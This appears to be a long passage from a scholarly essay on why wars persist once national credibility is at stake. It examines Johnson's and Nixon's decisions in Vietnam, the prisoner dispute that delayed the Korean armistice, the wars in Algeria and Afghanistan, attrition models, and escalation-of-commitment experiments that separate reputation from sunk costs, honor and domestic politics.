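On July 28 Johnson told the press that he was increasing the number of troops from 75,000 to 125,000, with more to follow (Johnson 1965, *Why We Are in Vietnam*). The version in UMass Boston's *Why We are in Viet-Nam* (1965) includes the credibility argument that if the enemy drove the United States out of Vietnam, no nation could ever again have the same confidence in American promises or protection. Johnson also spoke of the danger to the rest of Asia and of the terror that would await the South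 Vietnamese who had trusted him. A public speech is a poor guide to which reason mattered most to him. In *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, from his memoirs, however, he placed Rusk's worry at the center of his Vietnam policy. Memoirs tend to flatter the writer, but this account is consistent with the question he asked Ball in private.

### What Washington heard from allies and rivals

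Johnson's advisers disagreed about how allies would react to a withdrawal. At the July meeting Ball, citing Edwin Reischauer, the ambassador in Tokyo, said the Japanese thought Washington was propping up a lifeless government and would rather it cut its losses than fight a long war. Lodge answered that Prime Minister Sato completely agreed with American actions. Ball also said that Western Europeans thought the Americans had got into Vietnam imprudently, and that American troops in Berlin were what mattered for their own security.

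In his paper for the president, which Teaching American History reproduces as *Cutting Our Losses in South Viet-nam*, Ball wrote that the world knew the Saigon government was "a joke," so friendly nations would not see a withdrawal as a broken commitment. He added that Charles de Gaulle, the French president, had described Vietnam to him as a "rotten country" for a war. Ball expected allies to attribute an American retreat to the circumstances, much as Mercer later argued that observers do.

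A memorandum from George Washington University records that a group of advisers feared the opposite. They thought the effect in Europe might be the most serious, because de Gaulle would persuade some people that Europe couldn't count on American protection. So officials could find support for either prediction, and most of these reports reached Johnson through people who had already taken a side.

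The evidence about the enemy was less mixed. TIME reports that in April 1965 CIA director John McCone warned that bombing had, if anything, hardened North Vietnamese attitudes and that time would run against the United States. The Black Vault's *Communist and Free World Reactions to a Possible US Course of Action* (1965), an intelligence estimate written five days before Johnson's announcement, described the Communist leaders as confident that they would eventually win without making important concessions.

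### Waiting for Hanoi to break

The American strategy was attrition. General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, expected to inflict so many losses that the North would decide the South wasn't worth fighting for. The strategy could succeed without the North surrendering. In mid-1965 McNaughton put the chance of success by 1968 at fifty-fifty.

Mueller (1980), in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, asked why this failed. The official count of Communist military deaths from 1965 to 1974 was 950,765, against 220,357 for South Vietnam and 46,498 American battle deaths. The Communist figure rested on the "body count," which officers had reason to inflate. In a survey of American generals who had commanded in the war, 61 percent said it was often inflated. Mueller therefore estimated Communist battle deaths at 500,000 to 600,000. That was 2.5 to 3 percent of a prewar population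 of 20 million, which included the North and about four million sympathetic southerners.

He then compared this with a list of 100 international wars since 1816. Almost none of the hundreds of participants had lost even 2 percent, and most of the exceptions were countries fighting for survival in the world wars. Japan had lost 1.4 percent when it surrendered in the Second World War.

Mueller's percentage depends on whose population he counts. It would be between 3 and 4 percent if he counted only the North's 16 million people, and between 1.7 and 2 percent if he counted all of Vietnam. Every version is higher than Japan's. American battle deaths were about 0.02 percent of the American population.

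Mueller concludes that American leaders made a reasonable mistake, since almost any other opponent would have given up sooner and the Vietnamese Communists themselves had accepted a compromise with France in 1954. The North Vietnamese premier, Pham Van Dong, did tell an American reporter in 1966 that his country was preparing for a war of ten or twenty years. But Johnson was promising at the same time that Americans would not grow tired. Leaders in a war of attrition can be expected to talk this way whether or not they mean it, which is also why Russia's warning in 1914 was so easy to dismiss.

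Holding out in a war of attrition makes sense only if the other side may give up soon. If the opponent will keep fighting for longer than you are willing to, each further day of fighting is a pure loss. North Vietnam was close to being this obstinate. Mueller thinks its breaking point may have been near extermination.

In a comment published with the article, the political scientist Richard Betts put more weight on the difference in stakes. Hanoi wanted to reunify its own country, while for Washington Southeast Asia was a minor theater of the Cold War. He also thought both sides scaled back for years before Washington gave up. After the Tet offensive of early 1968, a costly Communist attack across the South, Washington stopped adding troops and Hanoi avoided large battles while it waited for the Americans to leave. Mueller's defense of American leaders is therefore strongest for 1965. By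 1969, those leaders had watched Hanoi absorb enormous losses for years, and intelligence analysts were telling them that it could replace them by fighting less.

### The study in the sealed envelope

After 1965, American officials constantly argued about how to fight the war but rarely about the consequences of losing it. *The Consequences of Defeat in Vietnam* (Lawrence, 2011) found only one detailed study of those consequences between the 1965 escalation and the end of Johnson's presidency. CIA Director Richard Helms sent the 33-page study to Johnson in a sealed envelope in September 1967. He promised that no other official would see it and insisted that his agency was "not defeatist."

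Helms's analysts assumed the war would end in a negotiated settlement followed by a Communist takeover, perhaps within a year. They expected Laos and Cambodia to fall too. But they thought Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and most of Southeast Asia would stay on the American side if Washington reassured them. They also thought most Western Europeans would understand that the United States had far more at stake in Europe, and that some governments might even welcome a sign that Washington was using its power more responsibly. The analysts judged the risks "probably more limited and controllable than most previous argument has indicated."

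The analysts did expect defeat to do some harm. The official summary in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* gives more space than Lawrence does to the damage they foresaw, including dissension at home. Still, they predicted much less damage than the estimate on which Johnson had gone to war. Nobody knows what he made of their prediction. Lawrence suggests he may have thought that the analysts were wrong, that he could still win the war, or that he couldn't risk looking weak before the 1968 election.

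### Kissinger, Nixon and the last four years

Henry Kissinger made the clearest argument for continuing the war to protect America's reputation. He was a Harvard professor who became national security adviser when Richard Nixon succeeded Johnson in January 1969. That month, he argued in *The Vietnam Negotiations* (Kissinger 1969) that sending half a million Americans had settled the question of whether Vietnam was important, because confidence in American promises was now at stake. Landau, in *Kissinger*, quotes his conclusion that "ending the war honorably is essential for the peace of the world," however the United States had got into Vietnam.

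This argument doesn't depend on the original reasons for intervening. Even if South Vietnam was worth very little in 1961, it might have become worth defending by 1969 because the United States had defended it. Ball had used the same premise in 1965 to argue for getting out early.

Nixon took the same position in public. In November 1969 he said that defeat would cause confidence in American leadership to collapse around the world. The following April, when he sent troops into Cambodia, he warned against the United States acting like "a pitiful, helpless giant." But he couldn't keep fighting at the same level. The day before his inauguration, he discussed with Lodge what to tell the South Vietnamese. According to the State Department's published record, Lodge could assure them of Nixon's strong support, but they had to understand that American opinion was "in a highly critical condition."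 Over the next four years Nixon withdrew American troops in stages, shifted most of the fighting to the South Vietnamese army, and had Kissinger negotiate with Hanoi in secret.

The agreement that resulted, signed in Paris in January 1973, can be compared with what each side demanded in 1969:

| Issue | Washington in 1969 | Hanoi in 1969 | Agreement of 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American troops | Leave in stages alongside northern troops | Leave unconditionally | Left within 60 days |
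| Northern troops in the South | Leave | Stay, since they were not foreign | Stayed |
| Government in Saigon | President Thieu remains until elections | A coalition replaces him | Thieu remained |

Hanoi got its way on northern troops. In the CIA's *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting January 25, 1969* (1969), Helms lists what Hanoi wanted from the new administration, including acceptance that North Vietnamese forces in the South were not foreign troops. Four years later, Washington let them stay. Betts notes that Nixon softened this concession by secretly assuring Thieu that the United States would retaliate if the North broke the agreement, but Congress later made retaliation impossible.

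Hanoi's main concession was to drop its demand for Thieu's removal. Nixon could therefore have left on Hanoi's terms in 1969, but probably not on the terms he signed in 1973. The extra four years of war kept Thieu in office, but a northern offensive brought him down in April 1975.

More than 58,000 Americans died in the war, according to American Diplomacy's *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007), about 36,500 of them from 1965 through 1968 and about 21,000 from 1969 through 1973. South Vietnamese losses rose as the Americans left, from about 64,000 soldiers killed in 1965–68 to more than 100,000 in 1969–72. Communist losses are hard to divide by period because the yearly figures come from the body count. General Vo Nguyen Giap, the North's commander, agreed in 1969 that he had already lost half a million men. If he was right, Mueller's figure for the whole war is probably too low, because the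 1972 offensive alone killed tens of thousands more.

By the last year of the war, Nixon and Kissinger seem to have doubted that South Vietnam would survive. In 1971 Landau was already writing about a "decent interval," the idea that Washington could accept Saigon's fall as long as enough time passed after the Americans left. White House tapes from the war's last year support this. On August 3, 1972, Nixon told Kissinger that South Vietnam would probably never survive anyway, and Kissinger replied that they needed a formula to hold it together for a year or two. By then they were continuing the war largely because of how its end would look. Nixon was also three months from an election, so he may have been thinking of voters as well as observers abroad.

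### Three readings of the motive

Fredrik Logevall, a historian of the war, argues that American leaders were defending three kinds of credibility: the country's reputation abroad, the Democratic Party's at home, and their own. HKS Student Policy Review quotes him calling Johnson "a bleak skeptic on Vietnam" who doubted both that the United States could win and that the outcome mattered to Western security. If so, a belief that South Vietnam was valuable can't explain why Johnson escalated. But it is difficult to say how much he cared about America's reputation and how much about his own. Advisers would have found it awkward to write in a memorandum to the president that he might lose votes, so the documents probably understate the partisan motive.

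Leslie Gelb and Betts, in *The Irony of Vietnam*, argue that each president did roughly what he thought was necessary to avoid losing, and seldom more. A telephone call published by University of Virginia Press as *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 10 June 1965* fits this argument well. McNamara says that he has a definite limit on the commitment in mind but that the military chiefs don't. Johnson asks whether the latest request is just their next step up the ladder, and McNamara says yes. Johnson could therefore see that more steps would probably follow, but he approved a larger force the next month. Betts adds that, with few exceptions, leaders made these decisions without illusions about the enemy.

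In any given year, a little more fighting seemed better than admitting defeat. That would explain why the war lasted so long even if no one was very optimistic. But Gelb and Betts's account is incomplete without a reason why defeat seemed so bad, and concern for American credibility is one possible reason.

Another explanation is that the leaders thought South Vietnam mattered. Mueller recalls that the reporter David Halberstam, later a famous critic of the war, wrote in 1965 that South Vietnam was perhaps one of only five or six countries truly vital to American interests. In an August 1965 memorandum in the State Department's *Vietnam June-December 1965*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called South Vietnam a keystone in itself and said that American prestige, credibility and honor were also at stake.

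The "domino theory," that a Communist victory in one country would topple its neighbors, makes these motives hard to separate. A neighbor might fall because the Communists now had bases on its border, or because it no longer trusted American protection. Vancouver Island University's *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam* (1964) tried to separate the two. It predicted serious trouble from Thailand to the Philippines, most of which would probably follow even if the United States had never become so involved in South Vietnam. Because that involvement had put American reputation at stake, the effect would be worse, especially outside Asia. A few months later, McNaughton gave reputation more than two-thirds of the weight.

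The evidence that reputation mattered is therefore stronger for the decision to continue the war than for the decision to escalate it. In 1965, concern for reputation was mixed with fear of China and fear that neighboring countries would also fall to communism. By 1969, Kissinger was willing to set aside how the United States had got into Vietnam and base the case for continuing on American promises. Concern for credibility at home and abroad very likely prolonged the war in those years, though nobody can say by how long.

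### Would leaving earlier have cost less?

Lawrence thinks the CIA analysts were strikingly accurate. Laos and Cambodia fell, but America's other allies in Asia stayed loyal and NATO survived. He estimates that winding down the war in 1967 or 1968 might have saved more than 25,000 American lives, while granting that the question has no definitive answer. (How rivals behaved after 1975 is disputed.)

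The loyalty of the allies after 1975 is weaker evidence than it looks. The analysts expected it because allies would understand that Vietnam was a special case. McNaughton could have expected it too, because by then the United States had lost many soldiers trying to keep its promise. Allies who watched Washington fight for eight years before giving up might not have been as calm if it had left in 1965, when it had lost few soldiers. Ball thought they would have been, but Johnson stayed in the war, so Ball's prediction was never tested.

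## Why is a war hard to end once reputations are at stake?

Kissinger argued in 1969 that Vietnam had become important because the United States had sent half a million soldiers there. This can happen in any war. A government that fights for a place shows others that it cares about the place, so giving it up later damages its reputation more than staying out would have.

### How fighting raises the stake

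North Korea invaded the South on June 25, 1950, and the United Nations Command, an American-led force, came to the South's defense. Its original aim was to restore the prewar border. After a successful landing at Incheon in September, it decided to eliminate the northern state instead, but more than 300,000 Chinese troops drove it back. By winter, settling for the prewar border, which would have been a success in July, meant abandoning the larger aim.

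The audience had also grown by December, when India was leading a group of thirteen Arab and Asian states that pressed for peace talks. Each side tried to make the other look like the obstacle. *Words of War* (Min 2025) describes how China demanded the withdrawal of all foreign troops, expecting Washington to refuse and everyone else to find the demand reasonable. After months of blaming the enemy for the war, a government will find it awkward to accept the enemy's terms.

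Leaders also stake their reputations on particular terms. In May 1952 President Truman said he would not "buy an armistice by turning over human beings for slaughter or slavery." After that, he could not send prisoners home against their will without going back on his word.

The war of attrition described earlier can include a stake that grows. Suppose again that the prize is worth 10 and that each day costs each side 1. The reputation a side loses by conceding now starts at 0 and grows by 1 every day, while winning adds nothing to a reputation. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side's daily chance of giving up after *t* days is:

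*h* = 2/(10 + *t*)

A side loses 2 by waiting a day, 1 from the fighting and 1 from the extra reputation it would lose by conceding tomorrow instead of today. It gains 10 + *t* if its opponent gives up first.

Each side's chance of giving up on a given day starts at 20 percent, twice the chance without reputations, because both sides want to get out before the stake grows. It then falls to 10 percent after ten days and 4 percent after forty. The average contest lasts only 3.3 days, compared with 5 without reputations. But a contest that has lasted 20 days will go on for another 10 on average, and one that has lasted 50 days will go on for another 20.

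This assumes that both sides see the growth coming. If each side treats today's stake as permanent, the daily chance of giving up is only half as high and the average contest lasts 10 days. A growing stake therefore does the most harm when governments fail to foresee it, or when they have already missed the early chance to leave. Ball foresaw it in 1965 but lost the argument.

### The fear of asking for talks

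A government that wants to end a war still has to tell the enemy. In *The Costs of Conversation*, Mastro argues that states will talk only if they think they have shown enough strength to avoid looking weak and believe the enemy has little capacity to escalate. Fearon, reviewing her book in *Roundtable XII-6* (Goldstein, Fearon and colleagues, 2021), connects this to the ratchet effect in economics. Without a court to enforce a bargain, the other side can respond to a concession by pushing for more, as Boris did in the bargaining model once Anna had shown she was flexible, and in a war it can also attack harder.

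Leaders on both sides of the Korean War saw risks in ceasefire talks. On December 3, 1950, with American forces in retreat, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the diplomat George Kennan argued that the Communists would take any request for a ceasefire as a sign that Washington would accept whatever peace terms it could get. Stalin opposed talks at about the same time because he thought they would help the UN forces gain time.

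By June 1951 the front in Korea had settled near the old border, and both sides had privately decided that they couldn't win outright. Mao still wrote that China should wait for the other side to ask for talks, and the White House had no immediate plans to ask. On June 23 a Soviet diplomat, Jacob Malik, suggested a ceasefire on a UN radio program. Washington spent almost a week working out how to accept without looking weak. General Matthew Ridgway then broadcast to the Communist commanders, "I am informed that you may wish a meeting." Talks opened on July 10 at Kaesong, behind Communist lines. The Communist press published pictures of the UN delegates arriving in a car with white flags, as evidence that they were suing for peace.

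The fear was real, but it probably didn't prolong this war much. Truman began to reconsider negotiations in March 1951, so the fear can account for a few months at most on the American side. Min thinks the talks, which lasted two years, began too early, before the two sides had learned enough from the fighting to agree on how the war was likely to go.

Dan Reiter, a political scientist who studies how wars end, points out in Reiter, Parameswaran and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable* (2019) that wars can drag on whether or not the two sides are willing to talk, because the terms each would accept are too far apart. He also asks whether offering talks conveys weakness or whether this is the diplomatic equivalent of an urban myth. Even if it is a myth, it can still delay peace if both governments believe it.

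### Fifteen months over prisoners

By early 1952 the main dispute in the Korean armistice talks was about prisoners of war. The UN side held about 21,000 Chinese soldiers and many more Koreans. Some of the Chinese had served the Nationalists before the Communists conscripted them, and many did not want to go home. The UN side would return only prisoners who were willing to go. The Communists demanded all of them, citing the 1949 Geneva Convention. In April the UN side made what it called its final offer. It suspended the talks in October, and they did not resume until April 1953. The two sides signed an armistice on July 27, 1953.

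Chang, in *The Hijacked War*, estimates that the prisoners' refusal to go home prolonged the Korean War by fifteen months. He counts 12,300 Americans, at least 90,000 Chinese soldiers and at least 140,000 North Korean civilians killed in its last two years. More than 14,000 Chinese prisoners went to Taiwan, so he calculates that nearly one American died for each of them. These figures overstate the deaths caused by the prisoner dispute, since the two years include months when negotiators were still arguing about the ceasefire line, but they are probably about the right order of magnitude.

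Prestige mattered to both sides. According to The Diplomat's *The Use and Misuse of History* (2024), Mao refused to concede because if Chinese soldiers chose Taiwan, it would badly damage his image and the Communist Party's. American bombs were falling on North Korea, and from the second half of 1952 its leader, Kim Il Sung, pleaded with Mao to give way.

American officials in the Korean War worried about looking weak. In July 1952 Clark, the UN commander, passed on his chief negotiator's view that firmness was essential and that the Communists might be bluffing because they thought they saw "weakness or indecision" (Clark 1952). The officials understood that the Communists also worried about looking weak. A State Department telegram recommended heavy bombing but advised against saying publicly that it was meant to force an armistice, because "Communist prestige" could then make an agreement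 harder.

Stalin, by contrast, wanted to damage the enemy's prestige, mostly by using other countries' soldiers. In his *Ciphered Telegram No. 3410*, he told Mao that a drawn-out war would harm the military prestige of the Anglo-American troops. After Stalin died in March 1953, his successors pressed China and North Korea to settle, and the Communists accepted the UN side's final terms on June 4. His death therefore explains the timing of the agreement at least as well as any change in how important Mao thought the prisoners were.

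The delay doesn't seem to have saved face for China. In January 1954 the CIA director, Allen Dulles, called the prisoners' release a great loss of face for the Communists, particularly after their threats and warnings. Chang reports that Premier Zhou Enlai still brought up the prisoners with Nixon in 1972.

It is less clear that this was fighting for a reputation for resolve. Mao had reason to fear that the prisoners' choice would make his government look unpopular, which is different from looking unwilling to fight. Truman may have refused to force prisoners home simply because he thought it was wrong. (How freely the prisoners chose is disputed. The Lieber Institute's *Prisoner of War Repatriation and Interpretive Choice* mentions reports of elaborate psychological campaigns to turn them against returning.) The negotiator's fear of appearing to waver is the clearest sign of concern about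 a reputation for resolve, but Washington also had other reasons for its position.

### France in Algeria and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan

The Algerian war began in November 1954, when the National Liberation Front (FLN) launched a revolt against French rule. France had just lost Indochina. Within two weeks the interior minister, François Mitterrand, told the National Assembly that Algeria was France, which left little room for a compromise on independence.

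In October 1958 Charles de Gaulle offered the Algerian rebels of the FLN a "peace of the brave" and said their fighters could come forward under a white flag. The FLN took this as a demand for surrender and refused. De Gaulle accepted in September 1959 that Algerians could choose their own future, but the ceasefire came only in March 1962. In between, the two sides argued about whether a truce had to come before political talks, whether the FLN alone spoke for Algerians, how to protect about a million European settlers, and who would keep the Sahara and its oil. About 25,000 French soldiers died in the whole war, and Algerian deaths ran into the hundreds of thousands.

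*The Credibility Trap* (Fisher, 2016) quotes Philip Gordon, a former American official, who said that France stayed partly because "if you pull out of Algeria, boy, you lose face." Gordon was speaking more than fifty years later, so his remark is weak evidence of what French ministers thought at the time. The FLN's refusal in 1958 is better evidence that a side may reject talks because of how accepting them would look.

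The Soviet Union sent troops into Afghanistan in December 1979 to support a Communist government. On November 13, 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev told the Politburo that the war should end within a year, or two at most. The last Soviet troops left on February 15, 1989, twenty-seven months later. Gorbachev gave part of the reason for the delay in February 1987, when he told his colleagues that they could leave quickly and blame their predecessors, but that India and African countries would see this as a blow to Soviet authority. About 2,000 of the roughly 14,000 Soviet soldiers who died in the war died from the start of 1987 onward, and many more Afghans died.

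Although Gorbachev was a new leader with a ready excuse for leaving Afghanistan, he still worried about the Soviet Union's reputation. But he also wanted the Kabul government to survive, and he wanted the United States and Pakistan to stop arming the rebels.

### Distrust as a rival explanation

In *How Wars End*, Reiter argues that the problem of trust Fearon identified also explains why many wars last. A peace deal leaves the enemy in place, and the enemy may attack again once it is stronger. It can therefore make sense for a state to fight on until it has disarmed the enemy or removed its government, even if its own reputation is not at stake. In September 1941, before the United States entered the war, General George Marshall and Admiral Harold Stark warned that an inconclusive peace would let Germany reorganize Europe and recover its strength. Fearon suggests that the same problem may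 help explain why the First World War lasted so long, since any peace that left Germany in control of Belgium would have made Germany a more dangerous opponent.

The two explanations overlap. The ratchet effect is itself a problem of trust, because showing flexibility would be harmless if the opponent could promise not to exploit it. But the explanations differ about which issues should be hardest to settle. If distrust is the main obstacle, the hardest issues should be those that affect who would win the next war.

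Distrust could explain much of the delay in the Korean negotiations. Both sides insisted on fighting during the talks because neither believed the other would stop. When they provisionally agreed on a ceasefire line in November 1951, the Communists used the next thirty days to strengthen their positions, as some American officials had feared. The negotiators also argued for months about inspectors, airfields and troop rotations. But the dispute over prisoners held up the armistice longest, and 14,000 soldiers would have made little difference in another war between China and the United States, so prestige and Truman's moral objection explain that part of the delay better.

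The dispute over the settlers in Algeria is consistent with distrust. France wanted guarantees that an independent Algeria could easily ignore, and most of the settlers fled within months of the ceasefire. Distrust also explains why Moscow wanted the arms supplies to the Afghan rebels to stop before it left. The Geneva Accords of April 1988 did not stop them, but by then Gorbachev was willing to leave without a settlement he could rely on, and the Soviet troops withdrew anyway.

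### What the statistics show

Min collected data on 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and found that talks took place on 17 percent of the days of war. He counted 189 periods of negotiation. The war ended in 34 percent of the periods that the warring states sought themselves, but in only 14 percent of those that outsiders pressed on them. We would expect this gap if asking for talks is damaging, since a government that asks anyway probably wants to settle. But we would also expect it if exhausted governments are more likely both to ask for talks and to make peace. The two groups are also hard to separate. Min puts all three rounds of the Korean talks in the first group, although he argues that outside pressure and political cover helped to start them.

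Min's *Talking While Fighting* (2020) reports that talks have been more frequent since 1945 but much less likely to signal the end of a war. Fearon notes that powerful outsiders have also pressed harder for talks since then. If the fear of proposing talks were the main reason wars continue, this pressure should have helped end them more than it apparently has. A government that can blame a mediator for its decision to negotiate may still be afraid to make the first concession.

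Carl Lawrence (2023), in *The Beholders of Time*, tested whether wars last longer when the state that started them already had a reputation for aggression. These wars were shorter, although he had expected the target to distrust such a state and fight on. In his simplest model, a war was about 40 percent more likely to end on any given day when the starting state's reputation for aggression was stronger by one standard deviation, a typical difference. But wars that followed a large shift in power between the two sides lasted longer, which supports the idea that distrust prolongs war.

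The result about reputation is fragile because it rests on fewer than 100 pairs of warring states, and the most extreme reputation score is almost eight standard deviations from the average, so a few cases may be driving it. A reputation for aggression also differs from a reputation for resolve, and Lawrence measured what states had done before the war rather than how much their leaders cared about appearances during it. Dafoe and Caughey's finding that disputes lasted longer under Southern presidents comes closer to testing the effect of leaders' concern for appearances, and it is in the opposite direction, although a president who keeps fighting for honor may not be thinking about future challengers.

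## How can reputation be told apart from sunk costs, honor and domestic politics?

Leaders who fight on in a losing war often say they are protecting their country's credibility, and they may believe it. But leaders would also fight on if they couldn't bear to have wasted thousands of lives, expected defeat to end their careers, or would be ashamed to surrender. Leaders with any of these motives might cite credibility, because it sounds like a matter of national interest.

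Dafoe and colleagues point out that nobody can observe a motive directly and that leaders have reasons to misreport their own. Dafoe had earlier written in *Resolve, Reputation, and War* (2012) that he had yet to find a war in which concern for reputation did not appear to play a major role. Reputation may matter in every war, but then we learn very little from finding the word "credibility" in a government's files, since we would find it in almost any government's files. Better evidence comes from changes in circumstances that should affect one motive without affecting the others.

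### Sunk costs and the wish to have been right

In the best-known experiment on throwing good money after bad, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played a company's financial officer. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, while the others learned that another officer had already chosen. All then saw five years of results. For some students, the funded division had recovered while the other declined, and for the rest it was the reverse. Finally, the students divided another $20 million between the divisions.

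Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it $13.1 million on average, while those who had inherited the choice gave it $9.4 million. When the division had done well, students who had chosen it gave it $9.2 million and those who hadn't gave it $8.4 million.

The company had already spent the same $10 million in every case, so the sunk cost alone can't explain why the first group gave so much more. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, in which people put more into a failing choice to avoid admitting they were wrong to make it. If leaders behave this way, the president who sent the troops should be more reluctant to withdraw them than a successor who inherits the same casualties.

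The finding has not held up very well. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 400 people recruited online. People again gave more to a division they had chosen themselves. Those who had chosen a failing division gave it $8.4 million, compared with $7.0 million from those who had inherited it. But both groups gave more to a succeeding division than to a failing one, which is the opposite of what Staw found. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects.

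The effect of personal responsibility looks sturdier than the rest. In *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, people were more likely to keep investing after a choice of their own than after one a computer had made for them, even when they knew that the computer had chosen optimally. So having made the original decision probably does make people slower to give it up, but I would not expect it to explain years of war without help from something else. (Researchers have also run sunk-cost tests on language models.)

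### Adding an opponent and an audience

In these investment experiments, participants had no rival to outlast. Rubin, Brockner and colleagues (1980) used something closer to a war of attrition in *Factors Affecting Entry into Psychological Traps*. Subjects paid for every tick of a counter and could quit at any time. Some were waiting for the counter to reach a number that would win them cash, and others for an opponent to quit first. Those who thought they had an opponent waited longer before quitting, particularly the men. They may have wanted to save face, but it could also make sense to wait longer for a person, who might give up, than for a number that may be far away.

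Brockner, Rubin and Lang (1981), in *Face-saving and entrapment*, tested the effect of concern for face more directly. They told half their subjects about the advantages of investing cautiously and the other half about the advantages of investing a lot. The second half invested more than twice as much. The instructions made a bigger difference to people with high social anxiety, who worry more about how others see them. The instructions also influenced anxious people in front of a large audience more than relaxed people in front of a small one. In another experiment, subjects invested more when the researchers made the costs seem less important, but making the rewards seem more important had no effect. The subjects' questionnaire answers suggested that concern about how others would judge them was part of the reason.

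An audience therefore doesn't always push people to continue. Its effect seems to depend on what people think the audience admires. A president who believes that foreign governments respect a prudent retreat has a reputational reason to leave. Ball made roughly this argument to Johnson in 1965.

These subjects were mostly protecting their image in front of the people in the room. They had no later opponents to deter, so the experiments are evidence more about saving face than about a reputation for resolve.

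### Leaders who have little left to lose

A domestic audience can also remove a leader from office. In *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action*, Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti summarize a 1979 simulation by Frederick Fox and Staw. Business students played administrators whose policy was failing. Those whose jobs were insecure and who had faced strong resistance to the policy were the most likely to commit more money to it.

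George Downs and David Rocke modeled the same problem in war in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994). Voters can't see everything a leader knows about the chances of winning, so they judge by results and remove leaders who lose. Suppose that continuing a war would bring the country losses of 30 units and a 10 percent chance of a victory worth 100. The country would lose 20 units on average by continuing. But a leader who settles now is certain to lose office, while one who fights on has a 10 percent chance of keeping it. The leader therefore has reason to keep risking other people's lives, much as the owners of a nearly bankrupt bank have reason to make risky loans with their depositors' money.

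Voters could avoid this by forgiving leaders who cut their losses, but leaders would then risk less by starting foolish wars.

Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that a leader's willingness to settle depends on how much worse a disastrous defeat would be for him than a modest one. A dictator with a strong police force can usually survive a modest defeat. A democratic leader will probably lose office after one, but can expect to go home safely. Both leaders therefore have a reason to settle before things get worse. Goemans thought the dangerous governments were those in between, repressive enough to have made enemies but not strong enough to crush them. Their leaders expect exile, prison or death after any defeat, so they lose little by risking a catastrophic one.

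He predicted that such leaders would raise their demands when a war went badly, because only large gains could placate their opponents at home. His main example was Germany in the First World War, whose leaders held on to ambitious war aims as their prospects worsened. Fearon argues that the war lasted so long because Germany's enemies could not trust it to keep a peace. His argument explains the enemies' behavior rather than Germany's, so the two explanations could both be right.

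In *The Decider's Dilemma* (2011), Sarah Croco counted a leader as culpable for a war if they were in power when it began or had a political connection to the leader who was. She found that culpable leaders were more likely than others to be punished at home for a poor result. They were also more likely to get a good result, as we would expect if they were less willing to settle for a bad one.

Croco's argument and Staw's both predict that a new leader will find it easier to leave a war, but they differ when the successor belongs to the same party. Staw's argument still predicts an easier exit, because that leader didn't make the original decision and has no need to justify it to themselves. Under Croco's, leaving may remain hard because voters may blame the party anyway. Gorbachev was in this position over Afghanistan, although he had little to fear from voters.

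### Honor without a future

According to Thucydides, Pericles told the Athenians that the war would not be over a trifle, because if they yielded, Sparta would immediately demand a greater concession. This is an argument from reputation, and it depends on Sparta having further demands to make.

An argument from honor doesn't depend on later disputes, because it holds that yielding is shameful whatever happens next. In the war of attrition described earlier, four later disputes created a reputational gap of 40, which lengthened the average contest to 25 days. Now suppose that no reputations are at stake, but each party would find conceding so shameful that it would give up 40 to avoid it. The contest would still last 25 days on average, and an observer could not tell whether reputation or honor was the motive.

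If we remove the four later disputes, however, the parties who cared about reputation have only the prize to fight for, and their contests last 5 days, while the others' contests still last 25 days.

Dafoe and colleagues, again following O'Neill, distinguish personal honor, which is having certain good qualities, from social honor, which is a group's belief that someone has them. Only personal honor gives a person a reason to stand firm in secret. A person defending social honor needs witnesses, as a person defending a reputation does, but doesn't need a future opponent. (Some societies teach people to treat an insult as a reason to fight, and these codes are hard to sort into one kind or the other.)

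### What each motive predicts

The table shows how each change should affect a party's willingness to keep fighting if the party's only motive is the one at the top of the column.

| Change | Reputation for resolve | Sunk costs | Domestic politics | Honor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody observes | Falls | No change | Falls, if voters can't see either | No change if personal, falls if social |
| No future challengers | Falls | No change | No change | No change |
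| A new leader takes over | No fall, and may rise | Falls | Falls, if voters don't blame the new leader for the war | Depends on the new leader |
| Losses so far are larger | No change, unless they have raised the stake | Rises | Rises, if the leader now expects removal for any defeat | No change, unless the dead demand revenge |
| An election nears | No change | No change | Rises or falls, depending on what voters want | No change |

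The cleanest test is to remove future challengers, because reputation is the only one of these motives that depends on them. This test is also the hardest to run outside a laboratory, since governments almost never believe they are in their last dispute. The closest substitute is to use a leader's time horizon. Dafoe reasons that new leaders should care more about reputation because they have longer to benefit from it and observers know less about them. He compared leaders' conflict behavior early in their time in office with the same leaders' behavior later on, and found differences consistent with this reasoning.

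By the same reasoning, if reputation is the motive, willingness to fight may rise under a new leader, who inherits the country's reputation but has to build a personal one. A sunk-cost explanation predicts the opposite, so a change of leader in the middle of a war is often the most useful event for telling the two motives apart.

### Applying the tests to Nixon

Nixon's decision to stay in Vietnam after January 1969 is a good case for trying to tell these motives apart, because he inherited the war and later recorded his own conversations about it.

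Nixon had not sent the troops and belonged to a different party from Johnson, so he was not culpable by Croco's definition. If presidents had stayed in Vietnam mainly to justify their own decisions or to escape blame for starting the war, Nixon should have left much sooner. He withdrew troops steadily but kept fighting for four years. This is evidence against both explanations, at least for 1969. The evidence is weaker for 1972, because by then he had invaded Cambodia and many more Americans had died under his command.

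In December 1970 Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Kissinger opposed pulling out of Vietnam in 1971 because any bad consequences might appear before the 1972 election. Kissinger preferred to leave in the fall of 1972, when they would come too late to affect the vote. Concern about what Moscow or Beijing would conclude gives no reason to prefer that date, so his preference is hard to explain by anything but domestic politics.

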